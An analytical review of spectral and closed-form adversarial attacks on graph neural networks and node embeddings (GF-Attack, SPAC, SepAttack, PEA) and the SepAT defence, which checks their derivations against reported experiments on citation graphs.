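The first step uses only the graph and the features, and the second adds the trained weights $\Theta$. For an SGC with $K$ layers, Chang and colleagues use $h(S) = (\hat{A} + I)^K$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops and $I$ is the identity matrix. With two layers, the resulting filter weights (last column of the table) enlarge the smooth patterns and remove the alternating one. The real SGC adds self-loops before it normalises, so its filter weights differ somewhat. A GCN also has nonlinear steps that no fixed filter can express, but Chang and colleagues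 extend the formula to it because Wu and colleagues had found that the two models filter similarly.

DeepWalk and LINE are not GNNs. They learn a list of numbers for each node (an embedding) from the links alone, and a separate classifier then uses the embeddings. DeepWalk generates random walks and trains a small language model to predict which nodes occur near each other, while LINE uses direct links only. Earlier work by Qiu and colleagues had shown that DeepWalk in effect factorises the matrix

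$$M = \log\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{bK}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}(D^{-1}A)^k\Big)D^{-1}\right)$$

Here $D$ contains the degrees, $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is their total, $K$ is the window within which two nodes count as near, and $b$ is a training setting. The sum in the formula is a polynomial in the averaging matrix $D^{-1}A$, so DeepWalk also applies a filter, followed by a fixed scaling and a logarithm. The filter's input signals are the nodes' identities instead of their features. LINE is the case $K = 1$.

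### The attack on DeepWalk that came first

GF-Attack borrows its method from Bojchevski and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018). They wanted to poison DeepWalk, but random-walk sampling is not differentiable, so they used the factorisation instead. DeepWalk's embedding keeps only the largest singular values of $M$, so its error depends on the size of those it discards. An attacker can therefore choose edges that increase the discarded values, without sampling walks or training an embedding.

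Recomputing the eigenvalues for every candidate edge would take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore estimate how each eigenvalue changes when the attacker flips the edge between $i$ and $j$:

$$\lambda' \approx \lambda + \Delta w\,\big(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big)$$

The number $\Delta w$ is 1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one. The values $u_i$ and $u_j$ come from a pattern like those in the table, scaled so that its squared values, each multiplied by the node's degree, sum to one. Linking two nodes where the pattern has the same sign pushes the eigenvalue up. The second term approximately corrects for the resulting increase in the nodes' degrees.

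They also built a gradient version of the attack. Over 20,000 candidate flips on Cora, with 32-dimensional embeddings, the gradient-based estimate had a correlation of 0.11 with the true loss. The closed-form score, which avoids gradients, had a correlation of 0.90 for the same model, even though it ignores the logarithm in $M$.

On Cora, the attack made the embeddings worse for classification by up to about 5% more than the strongest baseline did. On PolBlogs, a graph of political blogs, adding 6% more edges cut performance by over 23%. The chosen edges did not stand out by degree or centrality.

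A targeted version also estimates how the eigenvectors change and uses labels to train classifiers that score each flip. When allowed three more flips than the target's degree, it caused errors on 77.9% of Cora's nodes on average, compared with 33.6% for random flips.

### How GF-Attack scores an edge

Chang and colleagues apply the same idea to any model they can write as a filter. They start from the observation that trained embeddings often have low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of their content. A $T$-rank approximation keeps the $T$ patterns with the largest weights. If a good embedding loses little under this approximation, an attacker should try to increase what it loses:

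$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(S')X - h(S')_T X\|_F^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_{i>T} \lambda_i'^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i>T} \|\mathbf{u}_i^T X\|^2\Big)$$

The prime marks the altered graph, and $\lambda_i'$ is now the filter's weight on pattern $i$. The first sum measures how strongly the filter passes the missed patterns, and the second how much of them the features contain. For a GCN or SGC the first sum becomes $\sum (\lambda_i'+1)^{2K}$, with $\lambda_i'$ again an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix. GF-Attack maximises the right-hand side as follows:

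1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
2. List every edge that the attacker could add or remove at the target node.
3. For each candidate, estimate the new eigenvalues with the first-order formula and calculate the score.
4. Flip the candidates with the highest scores, up to the budget.

Suppose the target is node 2 of the five-node graph, the filter has order two, and the score covers the three lowest eigenvalues. Leaving out the feature term, the clean graph scores 1.03. The three edges that the attacker could add score:

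| Added edge | Score from estimated eigenvalues | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| 2-5 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| 2-4 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 2-3 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Edge 2-3 shows where the errors come from. The pattern with eigenvalue 0 has the values 1 and −1 at nodes 2 and 3, or $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$ after scaling. The formula gives a change of $2 \times (1/\sqrt{2}) \times (-1/\sqrt{2}) = -1$, so the estimated eigenvalue is −1. The exact value is −0.5, because the new edge doubles the degree of both nodes and halves the weight of each link. More generally, if two unlinked nodes share the same $d$ neighbours, the formula estimates that linking them changes their zero eigenvalue to $-1/d$, but the correct value is $-1/(d+1)$. The estimate is twice the correct size at degree 1 and 10% too large at degree 10.

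The estimates nevertheless rank the three edges correctly, and GF-Attack needs only the ranking. Bojchevski and Günnemann also checked the formula on 5,000 random flips in Cora and found average errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. However, most patterns have little weight at any given pair of nodes, so an average over all patterns can hide large errors in a few. Such errors are especially troublesome at low-degree nodes because, according to Lin and colleagues, graph filters become unstable when the changed edges join such nodes.

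Implementing the formula also requires the right eigenvectors. Chang and colleagues treat the patterns for plain averaging as identical to the eigenvectors of $\hat{A}$, but Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the two have the same eigenvalues and differ at each node by a factor of the square root of its degree.

### What the score leaves out

Chang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for ignoring node features, but their own algorithm, as printed, has the same limitation. It updates the eigenvalues for each candidate edge but not the eigenvectors. The feature term $\sum \|\mathbf{u}_i^T X\|^2$ therefore multiplies every candidate's score by the same number, which doesn't change their order.

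As printed, GF-Attack ranks edges by the graph alone. The 2020 paper leaves some doubt about this, because the feature term in its GCN formula uses the altered graph's eigenvectors. The extended version, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021), removes that doubt by using the clean graph's eigenvectors, and a later proof treats the term as a constant.

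The upper bound causes this loss because it sums the weights and the feature contents separately. Eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, so the part that the approximation misses is exactly $\sum \lambda_i'^2 \|\mathbf{u}_i^T X\|^2$, in which each weight multiplies the feature content of its own pattern. An attacker could calculate this sum from the clean eigenvectors with almost no extra computation, and the features would then affect the ranking. In the five-node graph, the word counts contain none of the alternating pattern, so giving that pattern more weight would raise a bound of this form without changing the filtered counts.

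The 2021 paper defends the bound with a theorem, which claims that if all the missed eigenvalues have the same sign, a flip that increases the bound also increases the true loss. The proof shows only that the bound and the loss both grow when any one eigenvalue grows in size. This does not prove the theorem for flips that strengthen some patterns and weaken others, as adding edge 2-4 does.

Suppose two patterns have feature contents of 9 and 1. Filter weights of 1 and 3 give a true loss of 18 and a bound of 100, while weights of 2 and 1 give a true loss of 37 and a bound of 50. Maximising the bound would select the first pair of weights, which does less damage.

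Eigenvalues alone also miss some changes completely. Suppose the attacker of the five-node graph removes edge 4-5 and adds edge 3-5. The new graph is the old one with nodes 3 and 4 exchanged, so every eigenvalue is the same. But node 5's only neighbour has changed from a paper with a count of 6 to one with a count of 2. The target node also has little role in the score, because it only determines which edges are candidates, while the score describes the whole graph.

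The low-rank argument also does not closely match the experiments, in which the score covers only the 128 smallest eigenvalues. On Cora, the "low-rank" approximation therefore keeps more than 2,000 patterns and misses only those that the filter already suppresses most. It is unclear which eigenvalues produced the published results. In the notes released with their code, Chang, Rong and colleagues give the 128 smallest as the default setting, but mention the largest ones in connection with the paper.

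### What one edge can do

These objections show that the theory does not fully explain the attack, but the attack may still work. Chang and colleagues tested it with the smallest possible budget, one edge per target node. They compared it with random flips, a degree-based rule, the targeted attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann, and RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change. The table gives the accuracy lost on Cora, in percentage points. DeepWalk has to be retrained on any altered graph, so its results are always for poisoning attacks.

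| Attack | GCN (2020) | DeepWalk (2020) | GCN, evasion (2021) | GCN, poisoning (2021) | DeepWalk (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.22 | 1.81 | 1.84 |
| Degree | 2.21 | 3.08 | 2.21 | 3.50 | 2.91 |
| RL-S2V | 5.20 | 5.24 | 3.25 | 4.10 | 4.52 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 3.62 | 6.29 | 2.83 | 3.89 | 8.63 |
| GF-Attack | 7.60 | 5.31 | 4.76 | 5.56 | 9.95 |

In 2020, GF-Attack did the most damage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, both on DeepWalk, an attack built for that model beat it, clearly on Cora and narrowly on Citeseer. GF-Attack was also faster, taking about 13 seconds per target on Citeseer, compared with 147 for the DeepWalk attack and 223 for RL-S2V.

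The size of GF-Attack's lead is less certain. Both papers describe training a GCN on the clean graph and then attacking it with the same loss, yet the reported drop was 7.60 points in 2020 and 4.76 in the 2021 evasion test. The tables give no error margins. Choosing edges by degree sometimes did nearly as well as GF-Attack. In the 2020 tests on Cora, it produced a 12.4-point drop on LINE, compared with 13.3 for GF-Attack.

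The attacker in the 2020 paper also had to know the victim's model type, because GCNs and DeepWalk each had their own version of the score. In the 2021 poisoning tests, Chang and colleagues used the GCN version against every victim. GF-Attack came first in 14 of 15 settings, and on Cora it overtook the specialised attack on DeepWalk. The DeepWalk victim also now used embeddings of 32 numbers instead of 128, so the score may not explain the reversal. Still, a score derived for one kind of filter worked against another, which suggests that the exact filter matters less than the theory implies.

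The theory covers only models whose filter is fixed before training. Chang and colleagues also tested GF-Attack on ChebyNet, which learns the coefficients of its polynomial filter, and poisoning reduced its performance on Cora by 9.1 points. They class GAT as a learned-filter model but did not test the attack on it.

### Whether the attacker needs to know the depth

The filter's order $K$ corresponds to the number of layers in a GCN, which an outside attacker may not know. Chang and colleagues tested mismatches on Citeseer by running attacks of different orders against GCNs and SGCs with two to five layers. Every combination reduced accuracy, and the attack of order five was usually the strongest, even against shallower networks. SGCs generally lost more accuracy than GCNs, perhaps because GCNs' nonlinear steps partly protect them.

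Chang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument in the 2021 paper. If all the eigenvalues in the score lie between −1 and 0, then each $\lambda + 1$ is below one, and $(\lambda+1)^{2K}$ shrinks as $K$ grows. The score for a large $K$ is therefore a lower bound on the score for any smaller $K$. They conclude that an attacker can pick a fairly large order without knowing the victim's depth. They prove a similar result for DeepWalk's window, but there the order must exceed a threshold that depends on the graph's eigenvalues.

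The mathematics is correct for GCNs, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A lower bound on a score may rank edges differently from the score itself. Raising $K$ also changes the relative weight of different patterns. An eigenvalue of −0.1 counts about 10 times as much as one of −0.5 when $K$ is 2, and about 360 times as much when $K$ is 5. The experiments on Citeseer are better evidence that depth matters little. The main GCN results don't test this, because they use an order of two against two-layer networks.

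### Changing the whole spectrum

Lin and colleagues also attack the filter through its eigenvalues, but they drop the low-rank argument. Their method, SPAC (short for spectral attack), maximises the distance between the eigenvalues before and after the attack:

$$\mathcal{D} = \|\Lambda - \Lambda'\|_2$$

Here $\Lambda$ lists all the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. Each equals $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue used so far. A GCN's basic filter is a linear function of these eigenvalues, so a large distance means a large change in the filter's weights.

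SPAC uses gradients to find the edges. It relaxes each possible flip to a fraction, follows the gradient of $\mathcal{D}$ for 100 steps, and then samples edges using the results as probabilities. The calculation doesn't involve a model, so SPAC still counts as gradient-free, but it has the usual problems of fractional edges. A faster version, SPAC-approx, tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest frequencies. It recomputes them exactly every ten steps and uses a first-order update like GF-Attack's in between.

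Lin and colleagues compared the attacks on a two-layer GCN, allowing changes to 5% of the edges. Misclassification rates under evasion (in %) were:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random | 18.9 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| DICE | 20.5 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| GF-Attack | 19.8 | 31.1 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| SPAC | 22.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
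| PGD-CE | 23.7 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 44.1 |

DICE is a simple rule that uses labels to remove edges within classes and add edges between them. PGD-CE follows the gradient of the victim model's loss.

GF-Attack raises the error on Cora by only 1.4 points here, less than DICE does. The test doesn't suit GF-Attack particularly well, since Chang and colleagues designed it to attack one target at a time, while Lin and colleagues spread the changes over the whole graph. SPAC beats GF-Attack on all four graphs, though by just 0.3 points on Citeseer. It falls short of PGD-CE on every graph except Polblogs, which has no node features. The gap between SPAC and the strongest gradient attack is much wider under poisoning. On Cora, SPAC raises the error to 22.2%, while Meta-Self, which differentiates through the training of a surrogate, raises it to 42.7%.

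The spectral distance can also strengthen attacks that already use the victim's gradients. Combining it with PGD-CE raised the error on Cora from 23.7% to 25.5%. With a much larger budget, the combined attack added more edges between papers of different subjects than PGD-CE did alone, and removed fewer of them. On an artificial graph, SPAC alone also linked separate clusters and cut edges inside them, which is roughly what DICE does using labels.

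Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their distance leaves out the eigenvectors and propose adding them in future work. Without them, moving node 5's only link from node 4 to node 3 gives a distance of zero.

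## The case for closed-form attacks that separate graph from weights

GF-Attack and SPAC score edges by eigenvalues alone, while Mafi and colleagues also use the eigenvectors. They change features instead of edges, which makes the problem simple enough to solve exactly for a linear network. The best feature change is the product of a part that depends only on the graph and a part that depends only on the trained weights. They call this the separation principle, and the attack built on it SepAttack.

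### The worst feature change in a linear network

Take a GCN with $L$ layers and remove its nonlinear steps. If the attacker adds a table of changes $\Delta X$ to the features, the class scores move by

$$R = \hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W, \qquad W = W_0 W_1 \cdots W_{L-1}$$

In this section, $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with self-loops, and $W$ is the product of all the layers' weight matrices, with one row per feature and one column per class. The attacker tries to maximise the spectral norm of $R$, which is the most $R can stretch a vector of length one. The budget $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squared changes to the features. When features are zeros and ones, each flip adds one to that sum, so $\gamma$ also limits the number of flips, but the simplified problem also allows fractional changes.

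The solution is

$$\Delta X^{\star} = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{(\sqrt{d_1}, \ldots, \sqrt{d_N})^T}{\sqrt{d_1 + \cdots + d_N}}\; w_1^T$$

where the degrees $d_i$ again include self-loops and $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ amplifies most. Every node's features move in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree. The proof has four steps:

1. Write $\Delta X$ as a sum of the graph's patterns (the eigenvectors of $\hat{A}$), each with its own list of feature changes. Propagation multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue $L$ times.
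2. Show that no mixture of patterns does better than the strongest one. Weyl's inequality bounds the effect of a sum by the sum of the separate effects, so spreading the budget gains nothing.
3. Point the feature changes along $w_1$, where the weights stretch them most.
4. Identify the strongest pattern. If node $j$ has the value $\sqrt{d_j}$, a propagation step gives node $i$ the sum of $\sqrt{d_j}/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ over its $d_i$ neighbours, which is $\sqrt{d_i}$ again. The pattern therefore has eigenvalue 1, the largest possible.

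A shorter argument gives the same result. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the norm of $R$ is at most $1 \times \sqrt{\gamma} \times \|W\|$, and the formula reaches that bound.

The degrees in the five-node graph sum to 13. With a budget of 13, the attacker would move node 1's features by 2, node 4's by 1.73 and the others' by 1.41.

The theorem concerns how much the scores change, and a large change does not always cause errors. The optimal attack shifts every node's scores in the same direction in class space, so it favours the same class or classes everywhere. Nodes that belong to a favoured class become less likely to be misclassified. The formula cannot account for this because it contains no labels.

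An attacker who controls only some of the nodes cannot use the full solution. Mafi and colleagues apply the square-root rule to the controlled nodes and leave the rest unchanged, which they describe as a heuristic. The norm argument also gives an exact solution for this case, which is the leading right singular vector of the columns of $\hat{A}^L$ that belong to the controlled nodes. Suppose the attacker of a one-layer network controls nodes 2 and 5. The square-root rule splits the budget evenly because both nodes have degree 2. The exact solution puts the whole budget on node 5, whose neighbour has the lower degree and so receives more of the change.

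### Two derivations that arrive at degree

The squares of the graph part show how the attack divides its budget between nodes. In the five-node graph the shares are 4/13, 2/13, 2/13, 3/13 and 2/13. These are also the limit of the random-walk scores that Ma and colleagues derived in 2020, once each column sum is divided by the number of nodes:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Limit | Squared graph part |
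|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.301 | 0.308 | 4/13 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 2/13 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 2/13 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 3/13 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 2/13 |

To see why, suppose the probability that a walker is at a node is the node's degree divided by 13. The walker is at node 1 with probability 4/13 and takes each available step from there with probability 1/4, so each of those steps has probability 1/13. The same is true at every other node, so each node receives 1/13 from each of its neighbours, itself included, and its probability stays the same. On a connected graph with self-loops, every walk settles into this distribution, wherever it starts.

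The two derivations make different assumptions. Ma and colleagues averaged over an unknown pattern of active switches and asked which nodes would increase the loss most if each received the same change. Mafi and colleagues removed the switches and asked how to divide a budget among all the nodes. Degree appears in both because both reduce the network to repeated multiplication by a matrix of edge weights, and after many multiplications only degree remains. With only two layers, the random-walk scores still contain some neighbourhood information that degree misses, although the difference is already small on this graph.

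The square root is specific to the GCN's usual edge weights. A GCN that takes plain averages has an asymmetric propagation matrix, and its best graph part changes with depth, approaching degree itself instead of the square root as layers are added. The square-root graph part is therefore not optimal for every victim, although anyone can compute it without knowing the victim, and Mafi and colleagues call it architecture-invariant.

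### What happens when the nonlinear steps return

Mafi and colleagues state that the solution of the simplified problem is an upper limit on what any attack can do to the real network, because the nonlinear step never enlarges a difference. This limit does not hold in general. One counterexample is a single node with one binary feature $x$, a hidden layer that computes $x$ and $-x$, and an output that adds the two after the nonlinear step replaces any negative number with zero. Flipping $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Without the nonlinear step, the two hidden numbers always cancel, so the supposed upper limit is zero. A valid limit would use the product of the separate weight matrices' norms, which can be much larger than the norm of the matrices' product.

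Gradient attacks on the real network confirm that SepAttack is not the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a two-layer GCN loses when every attack has the same total budget ($\sqrt{\gamma} = 10$) and may change every node. FGM takes one step along the gradient of the victim's loss, and PGD-40 takes 40. Cora-ML is a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and features that are not restricted to zeros and ones.

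| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 17.2 | 12.5 | 57.4 | 43.7 |
| FGM | 16.0 | 18.1 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| PGD-40 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 76.2 | 64.1 |

PGD-40 does more damage than SepAttack on all four graphs, and a single gradient step does more than SepAttack on two of them. SepAttack needs less compute than PGD-40, which takes 40 forward and backward passes. But SepAttack's closed-form solution is to an approximate problem, and here the approximation reduces the damage by between 6 and 20 points.

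SepAttack also uses a different kind of budget from the random-walk attacks. It changes every node slightly, by a root mean square of about 0.19 per paper on Cora, whereas Ma and colleagues changed 1% of the nodes a lot. On Cora and Citeseer, the altered features include fractions of a word, which no real paper could contain.

Degree makes some difference. When Mafi and colleagues changed every node equally but kept $w_1$, the attack lost 3 to 10 points, and randomising either part weakened it much further. There was an odd exception on Pubmed at the largest budget, where an equal change to every feature of every node, which requires no knowledge of the weights or the graph, did slightly more damage than SepAttack.

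### The targeted version

To mislead the network about one node $t$, the attacker tries to raise the score of the runner-up class $c'$ above that of the true class $c^*$. In the linear network the best change is again a product of two parts, but both are different:

$$\text{graph part} \propto \hat{A}^L[\mathcal{A}, t], \qquad \text{weight part} \propto W(e_{c'} - e_{c^*})$$

The graph part lists how strongly each node in the attacker's set $\mathcal{A}$ influences $t$ after $L$ steps. The weight part is the difference between the weights for the two classes. In a two-layer network with node 5 as the target, the influences are 0.42 for node 5, 0.34 for node 4, 0.12 for node 1, and zero for nodes 2 and 3. Node 1 has the most links but only the third-highest influence, so degree is a poor guide to which node to attack when the attacker has a single target.

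For binary features, the attacker multiplies the two parts to score every possible flip and makes the highest-scoring flips that are feasible. Mafi and colleagues tested this on 40 correctly classified nodes per graph, with five random seeds. In direct mode the attacker changes the target's own features, and in influence mode only its neighbours' features. IG-Attack, the slowest of the three methods, averages gradients over several intermediate values of each feature. The success rates (in %) with one and five flips were:

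| Attack | Cora, 1 | Cora, 5 | Citeseer, 1 | Citeseer, 5 | Time per target, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack, direct | 13.0 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 5 ms |
| Nettack, direct | 8.0 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 352 ms |
| IG-Attack, direct | 3.5 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 154 s |
| SepAttack, influence | 9.5 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 6 ms |
| Nettack, influence | 6.0 | 16.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 407 ms |

SepAttack also leads at two, three and four flips. With five direct flips on Cora, its lead over Nettack is small, at 46 successes (23.0%) to 39 (19.5%) out of 200 attempts each. The gap on Citeseer is much clearer, at 39 successes to 21. Even so, all the attacks fail on more than three quarters of their targets.

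The separation principle does not explain these leads. In direct mode the attacker controls one node, so the graph part is a single number and has no effect on which features to flip. Nettack maximises the same linear objective. Each flip adds a fixed amount to that objective, so a greedy search would choose the same flips as the closed form if it had the same weights and followed the same rules. The most likely difference is access to the victim's weights. Mafi and colleagues' comparison of attacks lists SepAttack as white-box and Nettack as grey-box, which suggests that SepAttack used those weights while Nettack relied on a surrogate.

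The speed advantage is easier to accept because two matrix products replace a search. As in GAIM, the formula gives the exact gradient of the linear objective.

SepAttack is called gradient-free, but it needs more than the trained weights. The untargeted version runs the victim model twice, once with the change added and once with it subtracted, because the nonlinear steps make their effects unequal. It keeps whichever does more damage. The attacker needs the true labels, or a good guess at them, to compare the damage. The targeted version needs the target's true class.

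### An impossible eigenvalue

Mafi and colleagues also attacked three small WebKB graphs of university web pages, Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell. Fewer than 30% of the links in these graphs join pages of the same class, a property called heterophily. SepAttack caused the highest average error on all three, exceeding the better gradient attack by 6.5 points on Texas, 7.8 on Wisconsin and 11.9 on Cornell. Its results also varied less between seeds, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 6.5 points, compared with 22.3 for PGD-40 on Texas and 10.2 on Wisconsin.

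Even before any attack, the GCN misclassified 38.4% of test pages on Texas and 59.5% on Cornell. PGD-40's large variation may also mean that its settings did not suit such small graphs, since it was clearly the strongest attack on the citation graphs.

The paper gives the largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix as about 2.23 on Wisconsin and 2.30 on the other two. Its appendix proves that this number is always 1 for an undirected graph with self-loops, but doesn't explain the higher values. The cause may be that web links point one way. If the matrix kept that direction, it would not be symmetric, and its largest singular value could exceed 1. Mafi and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign that a product of two parts describes these graphs less completely. By the norm argument, though, the best change is a product of two parts for any propagation matrix. Without symmetry,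 the graph part need not follow the square root of degree. The WebKB results are evidence that SepAttack can work on such graphs, but they don't support the theorem behind it.

### A defence derived from the attack

Adversarial training trains a network on altered inputs. It usually takes a lot of computation because each training step needs a new attack, which often requires many gradient steps itself. SepAT, Mafi and colleagues' version, uses the closed-form change instead. At every step it recomputes $w_1$ from the current weights and penalises the network if its outputs change when $\Delta X^{\star}$ is added or subtracted. The size of the change grows from zero over the first 50 passes through the data, because training was unstable without this.

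They reject the simpler idea of penalising the norm of $W$, because halving every weight would halve both the damage and the gaps between class scores, so the attack would succeed just as often. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the damage from feature attacks in terms of the norm of each layer's weights, and its defence controls those norms. The two positions are compatible because that defence pushes each weight matrix towards being orthonormal, which evens out how strongly the matrix amplifies different directions instead of shrinking all of them together.

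The table shows accuracy (in %) on the clean graph and under the more harmful sign of SepAttack, again with $\sqrt{\gamma} = 10$.

| Graph | Clean, standard | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, standard | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| Pubmed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

On Cora, SepAT reduces clean accuracy only slightly and raises accuracy under attack by 25 points, although the attacked network still misclassifies more than half of the papers. On Pubmed, it lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.0. Mafi and colleagues attribute the weak result to a penalty that covers the weight direction but not the graph part. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula, which penalises the full change, including the graph part.

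The undefended baseline on Cora also needs explaining. A GCN falls to 16.0% accuracy here, close to guessing among seven subjects, but a GCN elsewhere in the same paper keeps 65.4% under the same attack and budget. The experiments split the data differently, but that may not explain such a large gap. Feature scaling could also matter, because the same budget is a far larger change if each Cora paper's word indicators are rescaled to sum to one.

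Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that SepAT has not been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. SepAT protects a single direction, but $W$ has at most seven independent directions on Cora, one for each class, so an attacker could try the others. The paper also does not report testing the defended network with PGD-40, which would have been another obvious check.

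### Injecting nodes along the victim's own outputs

SepAttack requires weights that an outsider rarely has. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, look for a closed form that uses the victim model's outputs instead. Their attack, PEA, leaves the existing graph unchanged and adds new nodes after training, as someone might create fake accounts. It queries the victim model once.

The derivation uses a two-layer SGC without self-loops, whose outputs are $Z = S^2 X\Theta$. Here $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $\Theta$ contains the weights. The injected nodes have no features and no links to each other, and the matrix $S_v$ holds the weights of their links to the real nodes. Information can now travel from a real node to an injected node and on to another real node. The outputs of the real nodes therefore change by

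$$Z' - Z = S_v S_v^T X\Theta$$

Kohli and Sikdar's lemma identifies the links that make this change as large as possible. For any matrix $H$, the maximum of $\|BB^T H\|_F^2$ under the budget $\|B\|_F^2 \le \Delta^2$ occurs at

$$B^{\star} = \Delta\, u_1 v^T$$

where $u_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $HH^T$ and $v$ is any vector of length one. The reasoning resembles that of the separation principle, since the budget does most when all of it goes to the strongest pattern. And because any $v$ will do, the theory implies that one injected node is as good as a hundred with the same total budget.

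With $H = X\Theta$ the attacker needs the weights. The black-box version puts the outputs $Z$ in place of $X\Theta$ and works as follows:

1. Query the victim once and record its outputs for all the nodes.
2. Compute the leading eigenvector $u_1$ of $ZZ^T$.
3. Reverse its sign if most of its entries are negative.
4. Link every injected node to the real nodes with weights proportional to $u_1$, and set any remaining negative weights to zero.

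For tasks that classify or score a whole graph, the attacker must see the individual node representations before the model combines them, which requires considerably stronger access.

### Why the black-box step lacks a proof

Kohli and Sikdar justify the switch from $X\Theta$ to $Z$ with a chain that amounts to

$$\|S_vS_v^TZ\|_F^2 \;\le\; \|S^2\|_F^2\,\Delta^4\,\|X\Theta\|_F^2 \;=\; \|S^2\|_F^2\,\|S_vS_v^TX\Theta\|_F^2$$

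If this were correct, links that increase the left side would also increase the real damage on the right. The inequality holds, but the equality generally does not. For links of the recommended form, $\|S_vS_v^TX\Theta\|_F^2$ equals $\Delta^4\|u_1^TX\Theta\|^2$, which counts only the part of $X\Theta$ along $u_1$. The equality holds only if $X\Theta$ has rank one and lies entirely along $u_1$, so that every class's scores follow the same pattern across the nodes. A useful classifier of seven subjects is unlikely to meet this condition. The middle expression also depends on the budget but not on the choice of links, so it cannot be used to compare choices.

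In the five-node graph, propagation removes the pattern that gives nodes 2 and 3 opposite values, because its eigenvalue is 0. Suppose $X\Theta$ has a strength of 3 in that pattern for one class and a strength of 1 in the smoothest pattern for another. The outputs contain only the smoothest pattern, so PEA aligns its links with it. The squared norm of the resulting change is one ninth of what the attacker could have achieved.

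The support for the black-box step is therefore empirical. On the three citation graphs, links based on $Z$ changed an SGC's outputs about as much as links based on $X\Theta$, and on Pubmed the change was larger. A method cannot beat a true optimum, so the experiments must depart from the theorem's conditions. They do so in at least two ways: the victim recalculates its normalisation after the injection, and the attacker discards negative weights. The substitution probably works because, under homophily, the smooth patterns that survive propagation already hold most of the information about classes.

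### How the damage varies with architecture

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four victim models lost when the attacker increased the number of nodes in the graph by 5%. The random attack uses random link weights under the same budget. GIN, the graph isomorphism network, sums the representations of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them.

| Victim | Cora, PEA | Cora, random | Citeseer, PEA | Citeseer, random |
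|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 41.6 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| GCN | 39.0 | 30.8 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| GIN | 50.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The eigenvector adds about eight points on Cora for the SGC and GCN, but gives no reliable gain for the other two. Most of the damage comes from letting the attacker inject weighted links. The budget limits the sum of squared weights, not the number of links, so each injected node can connect to at least half of the nodes where $u_1$ is not zero. This is unrealistic for a citation graph like Cora, since no real paper cites half of the dataset and citations don't have fractional weights.

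The attack has little effect at smaller budgets. With 1% injected nodes, PEA lowered the SGC's accuracy on Cora by 0.7 points, less than random links (0.9) and ATDGIA (2.2), an injection attack that optimises the new nodes' features and links. With 5%, ATDGIA lowered accuracy by 28.3 points. PEA lowered it by much more, but so did random links.

GraphSAGE's resistance comes from averaging. When Kohli and Sikdar made GraphSAGE sum over its neighbours instead, its loss on Cora rose from 3.1 points to 49.3, and when they made GIN average, its loss fell from 51.7 to 4.7. Averaging divides by the total weight of a node's links, which limits how much the injected links can change the result. This protection disappears if the injected nodes have features. With random features, GraphSAGE lost 54.5 points under PEA's links and 52.5 under random links, so the choice of links again made little difference.

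The most dramatic result concerns software that accepts a matrix the user has already normalised. If the attacker can add links to that matrix directly, two injected nodes reduce an SGC's accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7%, and larger budgets do no further damage. Its F1 score, averaged over subjects, falls to 6.2%. A model would get exactly these two figures by assigning every paper to a single subject that makes up 27.7% of the test set. The two new nodes can outweigh the rest of the graph because, by the paper's formula, $\Delta$ is 3 here, so $S_vS_v^T$ can have an eigenvalue as high as 9, while the largest eigenvalue of the original $S^2$ is 1.

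### Molecules and traffic

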